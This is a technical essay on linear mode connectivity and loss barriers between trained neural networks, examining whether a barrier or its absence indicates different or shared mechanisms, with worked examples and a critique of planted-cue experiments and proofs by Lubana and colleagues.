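# Does a low loss barrier between two trained networks mean that they use the same mechanism?

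## Loss barriers and the two inferences drawn from them

A loss barrier is a rise in loss along the straight line between the parameters of two trained neural networks. The idea comes from research on the geometry of training. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) used it as a sign of how networks reach their answers. Two networks can fit the same data while relying on different features of the input. For example, one might rely on an object's shape and the other on its background. A barrier between the networks might reveal this difference. That would be a convenient test, because measuring a barrier requires only the two networks and some ordinary data, whereas finding out which features a network relies on requires inputs made for the purpose.

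### Weights, loss and minimizers

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Even a small image classifier has a few hundred thousand of them. A list of all the weights, θ, is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss, L(θ), measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on some dataset. Training lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes one small batch of examples at a time, finds the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a little in that direction.

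A minimizer is a setting of the weights at which the loss on a given dataset is close to the lowest possible. Lubana and colleagues count weights θ as a minimizer if this loss is below a small threshold ε. Because the definition depends on the dataset, a network can be a minimizer on its training images and do very badly on altered versions of them.

Two training runs on the same data usually end at different minimizers because they start from different random weights, process the examples in a different order, and often crop or flip the images at random. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) give two reasons why there are many minimizers. Large networks can represent many functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, and many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same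 function. Two networks that lie far apart in weight space may therefore compute different functions, or the same function with different weights. This ambiguity causes most of the difficulty in interpreting barriers.

### The linear path and its barrier

The linear path between networks θ₁ and θ₂ is

θ(t) = (1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

Every t gives a complete network with the same architecture, one that nobody trained, and its loss is as easy to measure as any other. The loss barrier is how far the loss on this path rises above the level expected from the losses at its two ends. Researchers use two versions of "expected". Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the average of the two ends:

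B(average) = max over t of L(θ(t)) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)].

Entezari and colleagues subtract the straight line between the end losses, point by point:

B(line) = max over t of { L(θ(t)) − [(1−t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)] }.

If the two ends have equal loss, both formulas give the same barrier. If not, either formula can give the larger one. Suppose the end losses are 0.1 and 0.5 and the loss climbs evenly from one to the other. The average is 0.3, so the first formula gives a barrier of 0.2, while the second gives zero. Entezari and colleagues prefer the second for this reason. Suppose instead that the end losses are 0 and 1, and the loss reaches 1 at t = 0.1 and stays there. The first formula gives 0.5 and the second 0.9. For two networks that minimize loss on the same dataset, the choice makes little difference on that dataset, since both ends are near the minimum loss. It matters a lot on data that one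 network handles well and the other badly, which is the kind of data that distinguishes networks by the features they rely on.

Two minimizers are linearly mode connected if there is no barrier on the linear path between them, and a basin is a set of networks in which every pair is connected this way. In practice, a small barrier counts as none. Frankle and colleagues measured error, where later papers often use loss, at 30 evenly spaced points on each path and treated a barrier under 2% as no barrier.

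In their main experiment, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network with random starting weights and trained both on the same data, with different data orders and random image changes. For LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the error on the line between the trained copies rose by less than a percentage point. For all the larger networks, it rose to the level of random guessing. They then trained the network for a while before copying it. For ResNet-20, which classifies the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, copies made after only 3% of training ended up without a barrier. For ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, this took 20%. Copies made later also had less training left in which to drift apart, but the results did not change when the researchers gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16, another CIFAR-10 network, a full-length run after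 the split. Two networks can therefore lack a barrier because they shared the early part of their training.

Architecture also has a large effect on the barrier. Entezari and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights on the handwritten digits. The barrier was about 0.02 between networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons and about 0.89 between networks with a deeper design, ResNet-18. Both architectures had under 2% error on the test digits. In their experiments, deeper networks had higher barriers, and widening the shallow networks beyond a certain point lowered the barrier.

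### Curved paths

In 2018 two groups independently showed that networks with a barrier on the straight line between them are often connected by another path where the loss stays low. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry that places a chain of points between two minima and adjusts them to find the path with the lowest peak.

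Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used simpler curves. One of them is quadratic:

γ(t) = (1−t)²θ₁ + 2t(1−t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

The endpoints θ₁ and θ₂ stay fixed, and a third full set of weights, θ₁₂, determines how the path bends. Each training step draws a random t between 0 and 1, builds the network γ(t), measures its loss on training data, and moves θ₁₂ slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. By the chain rule, this move is proportional to 2t(1−t), so networks near the middle of the path affect the bend most and those near the ends hardly affect it. After enough steps, the whole curve lies in a region of low loss, if such a region exists.

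Halfway along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90%, which is chance level for ten classes. Along the fitted curves, loss and error stayed nearly constant. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) have since reported low-loss paths, found by a different procedure, for an image-generating diffusion model and for a small model that matches images with captions. In several layers, however, their paths did not reach the target weights.

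Two networks have curved connectivity if some curved path of low loss joins them, which is much weaker evidence that they are alike than linear connectivity. Such a path has to be searched for, and Lubana and colleagues point out that the result depends on the data used in the search. The path is also not unique. Garipov and colleagues fitted two bent paths between the same pair of networks, which were 50 apart, and found that the paths' turning points were 29.6 apart. Predictions can also change along a path even though the loss stays low. Combining the predictions of one end with those of a network at least 40% of the way along lowered the error as much as combining those of the two independently trained ends. For this reason, claims about shared mechanisms rely on linear connectivity.

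### Reordering the neurons

A very small network shows how the straight line can also mislead. The network has one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. With input weights (1, −1), the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to (−1, 1) but leaves the output the same for every x.

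Suppose the task is to output |x| for x = 1 and x = −1. Both versions have zero loss. Halfway between them, the input weights are (0, 0), so the network outputs 0 where it should output 1, and the squared loss is 1. In general, the network at point t computes |1−2t|·|x|, so the loss rises smoothly from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0. Both formulas therefore give a barrier of 1 between two networks that compute the same function.

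Here even a curved path fails. The first neuron's weight has to get from 1 to −1 and must pass through 0 on the way. At that moment only the second neuron can respond, and it responds to only one of the two inputs, so the mean squared loss is at least ½ whatever the output weights are. A spare third neuron solves the problem:

1. Give the spare neuron the input weight 1 while its output weight is still zero.
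2. Shift the first neuron's output weight over to it bit by bit.
3. Turn the first neuron, now idle, round to −1, and let it take over from the second.
4. Turn the second neuron to 1, and let it take over from the spare.

The network computes |x| along the whole path, although the straight line still has a barrier of 1. Şimşek and co-authors proved a general result of this kind in 2021. As Entezari and colleagues summarize it, when the reordered versions of a minimal network are isolated points, adding one neuron to each layer connects them all. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result for linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation such as ReLU. The zero-loss settings of these networks can form disconnected pieces, and reordering the neurons moves a network from one piece to another.

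Larger networks have the same symmetry in every hidden layer. Let W and b be the weights and biases that feed a layer, V the weights that lead out of it, and P a matrix that reorders its neurons. Replacing W with PW, b with Pb and V with VPᵀ does not change the output, because the reordering of V undoes the reordering of W and b. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. Two independent training runs have practically no chance of arriving at the same ordering, so we should expect a barrier between them whether or not they use the same mechanism.

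Permutation alignment is meant to remove this effect by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before interpolating. Ainsworth and colleagues compare several ways to choose the order. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs up the neurons in each layer to minimize the total squared difference between their responses. This is a standard assignment problem that a computer can solve quickly. Weight matching uses no data and reorders the neurons to bring the two networks' weights as close together as possible. Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until the order stops changing.

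Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most solutions that SGD finds would have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered to align them. They proved this only for wide networks with one hidden layer at random initialization. Their evidence for trained networks is indirect. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers between independent runs looked much like the barriers between copies of a single network with its neurons randomly shuffled, as one would expect if neuron order were the main difference between runs.

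Ainsworth and colleagues gave more direct support. With weight matching, they eliminated the barrier between independently trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet their methods reduced it by 67%, and barriers remained between thin networks. They also constructed weight settings that no reordering of neurons can connect. SGD does not produce such settings, but they show that the hypothesis cannot hold for all minimizers and is a claim about those that training tends to find. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, still lists the hypothesis as a conjecture, and notes that barriers can stay high after good alignment because averaging the weights changes the mean and spread of the neurons' activations.

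For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, reordering is not enough. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, exploited further symmetries, among them rotations of the shared channel that runs through all the layers. The barriers they measured were:

| Pair of networks | No alignment | Learned alignment, shared channel only reordered | Learned alignment, shared channel rotated |
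|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models, book text | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

A researcher who had stopped at the middle column would have reported a substantial barrier between two vision transformers that have none once the right symmetry is taken into account. Finding a reordering that removes the barrier settles the question for that pair, but, as Ainsworth and colleagues stress, a failed search does not show that no such reordering exists. A barrier reported "after alignment" is therefore the barrier that remained after one particular search. Because there are so many orderings to try, they consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

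The positive case also has a gap, because aligning networks in pairs does not by itself show that they all lie in one basin. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the evidence supports a suitable reordering for each pair of networks, which is a weaker claim than one reordering per network that works for all pairs at once.

### Cues and counterfactual inputs

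All of this concerns loss on ordinary data, which may not reveal differences between two networks. For example, if every boat in a set of photographs is on water and every car is on a road, a network can achieve low loss by learning to label the photographs from the shape of the object or from the background alone. The background here is a cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

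The two networks respond differently to a counterfactual image in which the boat is pasted onto a road and everything else is kept the same. The network that relies on shape still classifies the image as a boat, while the one that relies on background now classifies it as a car. A network is invariant to the background if changing the background doesn't change its loss. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar when they are invariant to the same set of input changes. This definition is based on behaviour, so two networks could meet it while computing their outputs quite differently.

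### From barrier to mechanism, and from no barrier to mechanism

Two inferences connect barriers with mechanisms in this sense:

- There is a barrier between the networks, so they use different mechanisms.
- There is no barrier between the networks, so they use the same mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues assert the first inference, provided that one has allowed for symmetries such as the order of the neurons. It is equivalent to the claim that networks with the same mechanism have no barrier between them, so it allows networks with different mechanisms to have a barrier or not. The second inference is equivalent to the claim that different mechanisms always produce a barrier. The two inferences are easy to confuse. Lubana and colleagues observe that a fine-tuned network (one trained further on new data) often has no barrier to the original, and conclude that fine-tuning on clean data may not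 remove reliance on a cue. They word this cautiously, but only the second inference would justify going from "no barrier" to "mechanism unchanged".

Two small cases show that either inference can hold while the other fails. In the first, each photograph consists of two numbers, s for the shape (1 for a boat, −1 for a car) and b for the background (1 for water, −1 for a road). The network outputs w₁s + w₂b, and the correct answer is s. Weights (1, 0) rely on shape alone, and weights (0, 1) on background alone. In the training photographs s and b are always equal, so every network on the line between these two outputs (1−t)s + tb = s and has zero loss. There is no barrier, but the mechanisms differ, since for a boat on a road the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. The squared loss of such a network is a convex function of its weights, so no two minimizers ever have a barrier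 between them. The inference from a barrier to different mechanisms therefore holds trivially, because there are no barriers, but the inference from no barrier to a shared mechanism is false.

In this example, whether there is a barrier depends on the baseline. On the boat-on-a-road photograph, the loss along the line between the networks is 4t², which rises from 0 to 4. It never exceeds 4t, the linear interpolation between the end losses, so there is no barrier relative to that baseline, even on this counterfactual input. If the baseline is instead the average of the end losses, which is 2, the barrier is 2.

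The reverse case arises if the only networks considered are the network for |x| and its copy with the neurons swapped. The two compute the same function but have a barrier between them, so the first inference is false. The second is trivially true, because the only pairs without a barrier are each network with itself. Aligning the networks would remove this counterexample to the first inference, which is why the proviso about symmetries is included.

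Evidence for one inference therefore does not support the other. A counterexample to the first would be two networks that respond alike to the input changes in question but still have a barrier between them after every known symmetry has been accounted for. Two networks that respond differently but have no barrier between them are enough to refute the second, and finding a better alignment would not change that.

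## Networks trained with and without a planted cue

To test either inference, a researcher needs two networks known to rely on different features. Ordinary photographs make this difficult, because nobody can be sure in advance which features a network will learn. Lubana and colleagues therefore planted a feature. They trained one network on images with an artificial mark that indicated the label and another on the same images without the mark. Then they measured how well the networks on several paths between the two performed.

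### The definitions

Lubana and colleagues treat an image as generated from a list of hidden numbers, z = (z₁, z₂, …), called latent factors. One factor might set the object's shape, another the background, and another the angle of view. A process g turns the list into an image, x = g(z), and a second process turns the list into a label. They assume that the factors are statistically independent and that every image comes from exactly one setting of them, so one could in principle recover the factors from the image, z = g⁻¹(x).

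A unit intervention sets one factor to a chosen value and leaves the others alone. Write z(i→α) for the list z after factor i has taken the value α. The counterfactual image is then

E(x; i, α) = g(z(i→α)), where z = g⁻¹(x).

This operation recovers the factors of an image, changes one, and generates the image again. If factor i is the background and α stands for a road, it turns a boat on water into the same boat on a road. The new image keeps the original label.

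A network with weights θ is invariant to interventions on factor i if they leave its loss unchanged on average. With D(i→α) for the dataset D after the same change to every image, the condition is

L(θ; D) = mean over α of L(θ; D(i→α)).

For a given list of interventions, I(θ) is the set of those to which the network with parameters θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂). The boat classifier that relies on shape and the one that relies on background are mechanistically dissimilar, since each is invariant to changes in the factor that the other uses. An intervention almost always changes a trained network's loss at least slightly, and the definition sets no tolerance, so in practice somebody has to judge how large a change counts as a loss of invariance.

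Lubana and colleagues argue that it is enough to test one factor at a time, because a network that is invariant to two interventions separately must also be invariant to both together. Their proof assumes that the output stays the same on every possible input, but the definition requires only that the loss stay the same on one dataset, and under that weaker condition the claim can fail. Suppose that an input has six features, each 1 or −1, and that all six equal the correct label throughout D. One network takes a majority vote of the first three features, and another takes a majority vote of the last three. Changing any single feature leaves each vote at two to one or better, so neither network makes a mistake, and both are invariant to all six unit interventions. They therefore count as mechanistically similar although they use none of the same features. If we randomized the first two features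 together, the first network would be wrong a quarter of the time, while the second would still make no mistakes.

Mechanistic connectivity extends this to paths. Let Dᵢ be the dataset with factor i set to random values. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path γ, straight or curved, if both are minimizers on every such dataset and the path has no barrier on any of them:

L(γ(t); Dᵢ) ≤ (1−t)L(θ₁; Dᵢ) + tL(θ₂; Dᵢ), for every i and every t from 0 to 1.

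Taken literally, this definition is very demanding. A network that relies on the background has a high loss once the background is random, so it isn't a minimizer on that dataset and cannot be mechanistically connected to any network, even itself. Lubana and colleagues also give a looser explanation, which requires only that moving along the path not increase the loss on any of the counterfactual datasets, so that all the networks on the path have the same invariances. Their results make more sense on this reading.

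### Three planted cues

Nobody knows the process g for real photographs. A planted cue avoids this problem because whoever added it can also move or remove it. Lubana and colleagues built three datasets with such cues.

The first adds a box of 3×3 pixels to each 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 photograph. The box's position depends on the label, so it is in one place for aeroplanes and another for cats.

The second uses CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The colour of the box gives the first digit of the class number, and its position gives the second. Either cue alone narrows the choice to ten classes, so a network has to combine them to identify the class.

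The third, Dominoes, follows a 2020 design by Shah and co-authors. It joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images that also has ten classes. Each class of photograph always goes with the same class of clothing. The cue is a whole picture that varies from one example to the next, so a network has to learn to recognize ten kinds of clothing before it can use the cue.

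The training sets differ in how many images carry the cue. For a proportion of 80%, the first 80% of the images in each class have the cue and the rest are clean. When the cue is present, it always indicates the correct label. This setup departs from the formal definitions in one respect, which is that the cue's value in the training data follows from the label and so is not independent of the photograph. The experimenters can still change the cue and the photograph separately, which is all their tests require.

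On each dataset they trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-18 and VGG-13 (a slightly smaller version of VGG-16). They trained for 100 passes through the data and left out the usual random cropping and flipping, which would have moved the boxes.

### Why an easy cue displaces the natural features

A network trained on marked images could use both the mark and the photograph. Lubana and colleagues assumed it would neglect the photograph because of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Their design and Dominoes both build on Shah and colleagues' study of this bias.

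They also demonstrated the bias on artificial data, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each of the 50,000 inputs was a list of 128 numbers, two of which each predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold on the easy number separated the two classes. Along the hard number, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. When both numbers were predictive in training, randomizing the easy one afterwards changed the loss by an average of 18.84 over three runs, while randomizing the hard one changed it by 0.0. The network did learn the hard number when it was the only predictive one in training, and randomizing it then changed the loss by 26.31.

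Until recently, there was little theory of how this happens in nonlinear networks under ordinary training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Its inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The correct label is −x₁x₂, which is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they agree, so neither number alone predicts the label. The third number, x₃, is the cue. It equals the label in a fraction 1−λ of the examples and −1 times the label in the rest.

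Their main theorem covers very reliable cues, for which λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. With high probability, the trained network is then close to 100% accurate on examples where the cue agrees with the label and close to 0% accurate on examples where it does not. The network does not learn the real rule, even though it sees about as many examples as it would need to learn it if there were no cue.

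The analysis divides training into phases:

1. Within a very few steps, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as its output weight, so that the neuron pushes the answer in the direction of the cue.
2. The weight on the cue then grows exponentially and overtakes all the others.
3. Once the network classifies the agreeing examples by a wide margin, they produce hardly any gradient. Since nearly all the data are of this kind, learning slows down, and the weights that would compute the real rule stay small.

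The theorem assumes that misleading examples are vanishingly rare. For a constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network instead keeps the cue, eventually learns the real rule as well, and handles the two in separate groups of neurons. The networks trained on a mixture of marked and clean images are closer to the constant-λ case, although the clean images have no cue, while LaBonte and Muthukumar's misleading examples have a misleading one.

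A network can rely on a cue for reasons other than simplicity. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) cites cases in which networks use a cue that is no easier to learn than the intended feature. It also notes that networks may use a cue because it is less noisy than the intended feature and therefore predicts the label better on the data at hand. The planted boxes also have this advantage, since they always match the correct label.

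### Four versions of the test images

To find out what a trained network relies on, Lubana and colleagues tested it on four versions of the same images. They left the cue as it was, removed it, randomized it (for instance by putting the box in a random place), or kept the cue and replaced the photograph with a random one. In the last version, the right answer is still the one the cue indicates.

The results one should expect depend on how the network uses the two sources of information:

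| Test version | Network that uses only the photograph | Network that uses only the cue | Network that uses the cue if there is one, and otherwise the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue kept | high accuracy | high accuracy | high accuracy |
| Cue removed | high accuracy | chance | high accuracy |
| Cue randomized | high accuracy | chance | chance |
| Photograph randomized | chance | high accuracy | high accuracy |

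Testing with the cue present does not distinguish these networks from one another. Testing with the cue removed would make the network in the last column look sound, even though a misplaced box misleads it completely. Only the randomized versions reveal this.

Training on a mixture of marked and clean images favours the behaviour in the last column, because the clean images can only be classified from the photograph. Lubana and colleagues report that when every training image had a cue, the network became entirely invariant to the photograph. On marked images, these two kinds of network belong to the same class under the formal definition, since both are invariant to the photograph but not to the cue. However, only the kind trained on the mixture can classify a clean photograph.

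For networks trained without a cue, Lubana and colleagues give exact figures from a side experiment. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on only 2,500 clean images, which explains the low accuracy overall (all values in per cent):

| Dataset | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomized | Photograph randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with box | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |
| CIFAR-100 with coloured box | 16.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 1.19 |
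| Dominoes | 48.5 | 31 | 31 | 10.8 |

On the two box datasets, these networks show the same pattern as the first column of the previous table. The box doesn't affect their accuracy, wherever it is, and with a random photograph their accuracy falls to chance, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred.

On Dominoes, the network had never seen a photograph with a picture of clothing attached, and attaching one lowered its accuracy from 48.5% to 31%. The drop was the same whether or not the clothing matched the label, so the network was not using the clothing as a cue and the extra picture only disturbed it. By the formal definition, though, this network is not invariant to removing or adding the cue, and comparing only marked and unmarked images would suggest that it relies on the clothing. Comparing images where the cue is kept with images where it is randomized avoids this mistake.

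### The paths between the networks

The main comparison paired networks trained on the original images with networks trained on images with cues, at one of several proportions. On the box datasets, randomizing the cue greatly reduced the accuracy of the cue-trained network but didn't change that of the network trained without cues, so the two were mechanistically dissimilar, as intended.

Lubana and colleagues then examined four paths between the two networks:

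- the straight line
- the straight line after permutation alignment, with the neurons of the cue-trained network reordered to match those of the cue-free one
- a quadratic curve fitted on images with cues
- a quadratic curve fitted on images without cues.

They tested networks along each path on all four versions of the images. They plot both loss and accuracy, but mostly report accuracy because the loss can grow without limit on images that lack the feature a network depends on.

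For both architectures and all three datasets, it was easy to find a quadratic curve between the two networks that kept performance high on a given dataset. A straight line did not keep performance high, even after permutation alignment. Two networks can therefore have very different mechanisms and still be joined by a simple curve of low loss.

It makes sense to measure the barrier on images with the cue, since both networks of a pair should do well on them. The cue-trained network can use the box, and the cue-free network ignores it. Images without the cue also work for networks that saw some of them in training, but not for a network trained only on images with the cue, because they contain no information it can use. In Dominoes, even images with the cue may be unsuitable. If the attached clothing reduced the accuracy of the cue-free networks in the main comparison as much as it did for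 the one trained on 2,500 images, they were not minimizers on the data with the cue, and linear connectivity as defined does not apply.

No path maintained performance on all the counterfactual versions. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the endpoints guarantee it. Every path connects a network that does well when the cue is random to one that does badly, so accuracy on those images has to fall somewhere along the path.

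The change does not have to affect the training loss. In the earlier example of linear networks with output (1−t)s + tb, where s is the shape and b is the background, the training loss was zero along the whole line. If b is random, the sign of the output matches s before the midpoint and b after it, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50% at t = ½. In the image experiments, networks at different points on the quadratic curves also responded differently to the counterfactual images.

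Lubana and colleagues also found that quadratic curves fitted to have low loss on one version of the images did not in general have low loss on the counterfactual versions. A claim that a low-loss quadratic path connects two networks is therefore incomplete unless it names the data. A straight line is not fitted to data, so its position depends only on the two networks and the order of their neurons, although its loss still depends on the test data.

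### Which inference the comparison supports

Lubana and colleagues present these results together with their conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms. But the results better support the inference from no barrier to a shared mechanism, because they chose pairs of networks with different mechanisms and found a barrier between them. No result could have refuted the conjecture, because the networks were already known to have different mechanisms.

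*A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, a workshop version of the same project by Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, states the finding in the direction that this design supports. Its abstract says that "linearly-connected modes are mechanistically similar". The full paper reverses the direction and says that its claims do not rule out linear connectivity between dissimilar networks, though it describes such exceptions as mainly theoretical.

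The comparison lacks a control, even for the inference that it does fit. If two cue-free ResNet-18 networks trained from different random starting weights still had a barrier between them after the same alignment, a barrier between a cue-trained and a cue-free network would not be evidence about the cue. Lubana and colleagues describe no such cue-free pair among their image classifiers, though they include one in a smaller experiment with a single hidden layer. Ainsworth and co-authors managed to connect ResNets on CIFAR-10, but those networks were wide, so their result does not settle whether two cue-free ResNet-18 networks would have a barrier. A controlled test would compare the barrier for mixed pairs with the barrier for matched pairs after the same alignment, because the cue could explain only the difference between them.

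The quality of the alignment also matters. Lubana and colleagues matched neurons by their activations one layer at a time, which does not guarantee the best ordering, and they used clean images for the matching. A few trials using images with the cue made no noticeable difference. They suggest this is because one network of each pair is invariant to the cue, so its neurons respond the same way to both kinds of image and the target of the matching stays the same. This argument covers only one network of the pair, since the neurons of the cue-trained network do respond to the cue. The trials are better evidence than the explanation, but Lubana and colleagues describe them as minimal.

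Lubana and colleagues also had to consider symmetries other than the order of the neurons. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant doesn't change the output. In principle, this rescaling could put a barrier between two equivalent networks. They think it is unlikely to matter here, because training with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, tends to balance the sizes of the weights in neighbouring layers and so favours one of the many rescaled versions. This argument is reasonable for these classifiers, but they did not test it by also aligning the scales.

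### Artificial cues and chosen interventions

A box of nine pixels is an unusually clean shortcut because it looks the same every time, is never wrong, and has nothing to do with the content of the photograph. Natural cues are less consistent. A standard example, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses throughout, is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often in front of water in the world as well as in the dataset, so the background predicts the label, but imperfectly, and both water and land vary widely in appearance. A network may rely on the background to some degree, for some species, and in some kinds of light. Experiments with an all-or-nothing cue cannot show whether there would still be a clear barrier between networks whose reliance on the background differs only slightly.

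Counterfactual images are also harder to make. Moving a box takes a line of code, but replacing the lake behind a duck without changing anything else requires editing the picture or generating a new one. Flaws in the editing may also affect the network, as the attached clothing did in Dominoes. Lubana and colleagues proposed using generative models to produce counterfactuals for natural images, but left this to future work. For shortcuts that nobody planted, they pointed to text experiments that Juneja and co-authors ran at about the same time, in which language models with a barrier between them generalized in different ways.

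The criterion compares networks only under the chosen interventions. These experiments vary only the cue and the photograph as a whole, so they cannot show whether a network relies on the object's shape, its texture or the background. One cue-free network might recognize aeroplanes by their wings and another by the blue sky around them. Both would pass the test with the box in a random place and fall to chance with a random photograph, so they would count as mechanistically similar.

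## What has been proved about barriers and mechanisms

Experiments with planted cues cover only particular pairs of trained networks. Lubana and colleagues offer a general conjecture and a partial proof. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ both minimize the loss on the same dataset. Conjecture 1 is that if a loss barrier separates them and no symmetry of the architecture removes it, the two networks are mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that one is invariant to some input change that affects the other.

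The conjecture allows for all architectural symmetries in the main text, but only for reordering the neurons in the appendix. Consider a network with a single hidden neuron, v·ReLU(wx). The weights (w, v) = (1, 1) and (4, ¼) give the same output for every x, and with one neuron there is nothing to reorder. Halfway between them the weights are (2.5, 0.625), so for x = 1 the network outputs about 1.56 instead of 1, and the squared loss is about 0.32. The appendix version is therefore false for minimizers in general. It could still hold for the minimizers that training finds, which are the ones Lubana and colleagues mean, since they expect weight decay to rule out unbalanced weights like (4, ¼).

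The conjecture also depends on the list of input changes considered. A longer list makes the conjecture easier to satisfy, because fewer pairs of networks count as similar. If the list is empty, every pair counts as similar, so any barrier that remained after accounting for the symmetries would refute the conjecture.

### The simplified setting

The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

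f(x; W) = (1/N) · [ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_N·x)].

Training changes only the input weights w₁, …, w_N. The output is the average of the neurons' outputs, so every output weight is fixed at 1/N. The labels are 0 and 1. Lubana and colleagues assume that every minimizer has zero loss, so its output equals the label on every training input.

Each input contains several attributes that predict the label, along with random numbers that do not. An even number K measures an attribute's complexity. In the simplicity-bias experiment, the easy number is an attribute with K = 0 and the hard number is one with K = 4. Apart from scaling and a little noise, the hard number is −2, 0 or 2 for inputs with label 1 and −1 or 1 for inputs with label 0.

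### Zero loss on the line fixes which neurons are active

A neuron with weights w is active on an input x if w·x is positive. A network's activation pattern on x is the list of its active neurons. Two networks match in activation patterns if a single reordering of one network's neurons makes the patterns agree on every input in the dataset.

Lemma 2 in the appendix is that two minimizers with no barrier between them have the same activation patterns on the training data. Lubana and colleagues derive it by differentiating the output along the linear path, but there is a shorter way to see it:

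1. Both ends have zero loss, so if there is no barrier, every network on the line has zero loss too. On each training input, the output stays equal to the label all the way along.
2. The sum w·x that feeds a neuron changes at a constant rate along the line. If it has the same sign at both ends, the neuron's output also changes at a constant rate.
3. If it changes sign, the neuron's output falls below the straight line between its two end values. For example, if w·x goes from 1 to −1, the neuron outputs 0 at the midpoint, where the straight line would give ½.
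4. All the neurons have the same positive output weight and none can rise above its own straight line, so no other neuron can make up the shortfall. The network's output would drop below the label, which contradicts step 1. Hence no neuron switches.

The only exception is a neuron for which w·x is zero at one end. Conversely, if the patterns agree, every neuron's output changes at a constant rate, so the network's output stays equal to the label and there is no barrier.

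This part of the argument is close to sound, but it relies on the loss being exactly zero. In a network with 512 neurons, one neuron whose input goes from 1 to −1 lowers the output at the midpoint by about 0.001, which adds about a millionth to the squared loss on that input. Fifty such neurons would add only about 0.002. Researchers treat small barriers as no barrier, so two networks can count as having no barrier even when many of their neurons respond differently.

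### From attributes to activation patterns

Lemma 3 describes the simplicity bias, by which gradient descent finds a network that is invariant to all but the simplest of several attributes that predict the label perfectly. Lubana and colleagues restate this lemma from earlier research and do not prove it. If it always held, two networks trained on the same data would use the same attribute, so the second network would have to be trained on different data to use a different one. For example, one could train it on inputs where the simpler of two attributes is random, then test it on inputs where both attributes predict the label.

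According to Lemma 4, networks that rely on attributes of different complexity cannot have matching activation patterns, however their neurons are ordered. The proof assigns each neuron of a network that relies on an attribute of complexity K a probability of 1/(2K) of being active on a random input. If the complexities differ, so do these probabilities, and for any pairing of the neurons there must be inputs on which one neuron of a pair is active and the other is not. This last step is correct, since neurons that always agreed would be active equally often. But the proof does not derive the probability, and for the easy attribute, with K = 0, the formula divides by zero. Elsewhere in the appendix, Lubana and colleagues describe the neurons of a network that uses the easy attribute as always active. That cannot be right for a network with zero loss, because an average of non-negative outputs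 is 0 only if every neuron is inactive.

Theorem 1 combines the lemmas. If two minimizers on the same dataset rely on attributes of different complexity, then by Lemma 4 no reordering makes their activation patterns match, so by Lemma 2 no reordering removes the barrier between them.

A more basic difficulty is that the network in the proof cannot use the hard attribute alone. An average of ReLU neurons is a convex function of the input, so its value midway between two inputs is never more than the average of its values at those inputs. The hard attribute requires an output of 0 at −1, 1 at 0, and 0 at 1, but a convex function that is 0 at −1 and at 1 can be at most 0 in between. Every attribute with K of 2 or more contains these three bands, so the network can use only an attribute with K = 0. Unless a network also uses the random numbers in its training inputs, there is no pair of zero-loss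 networks for the theorem to apply to.

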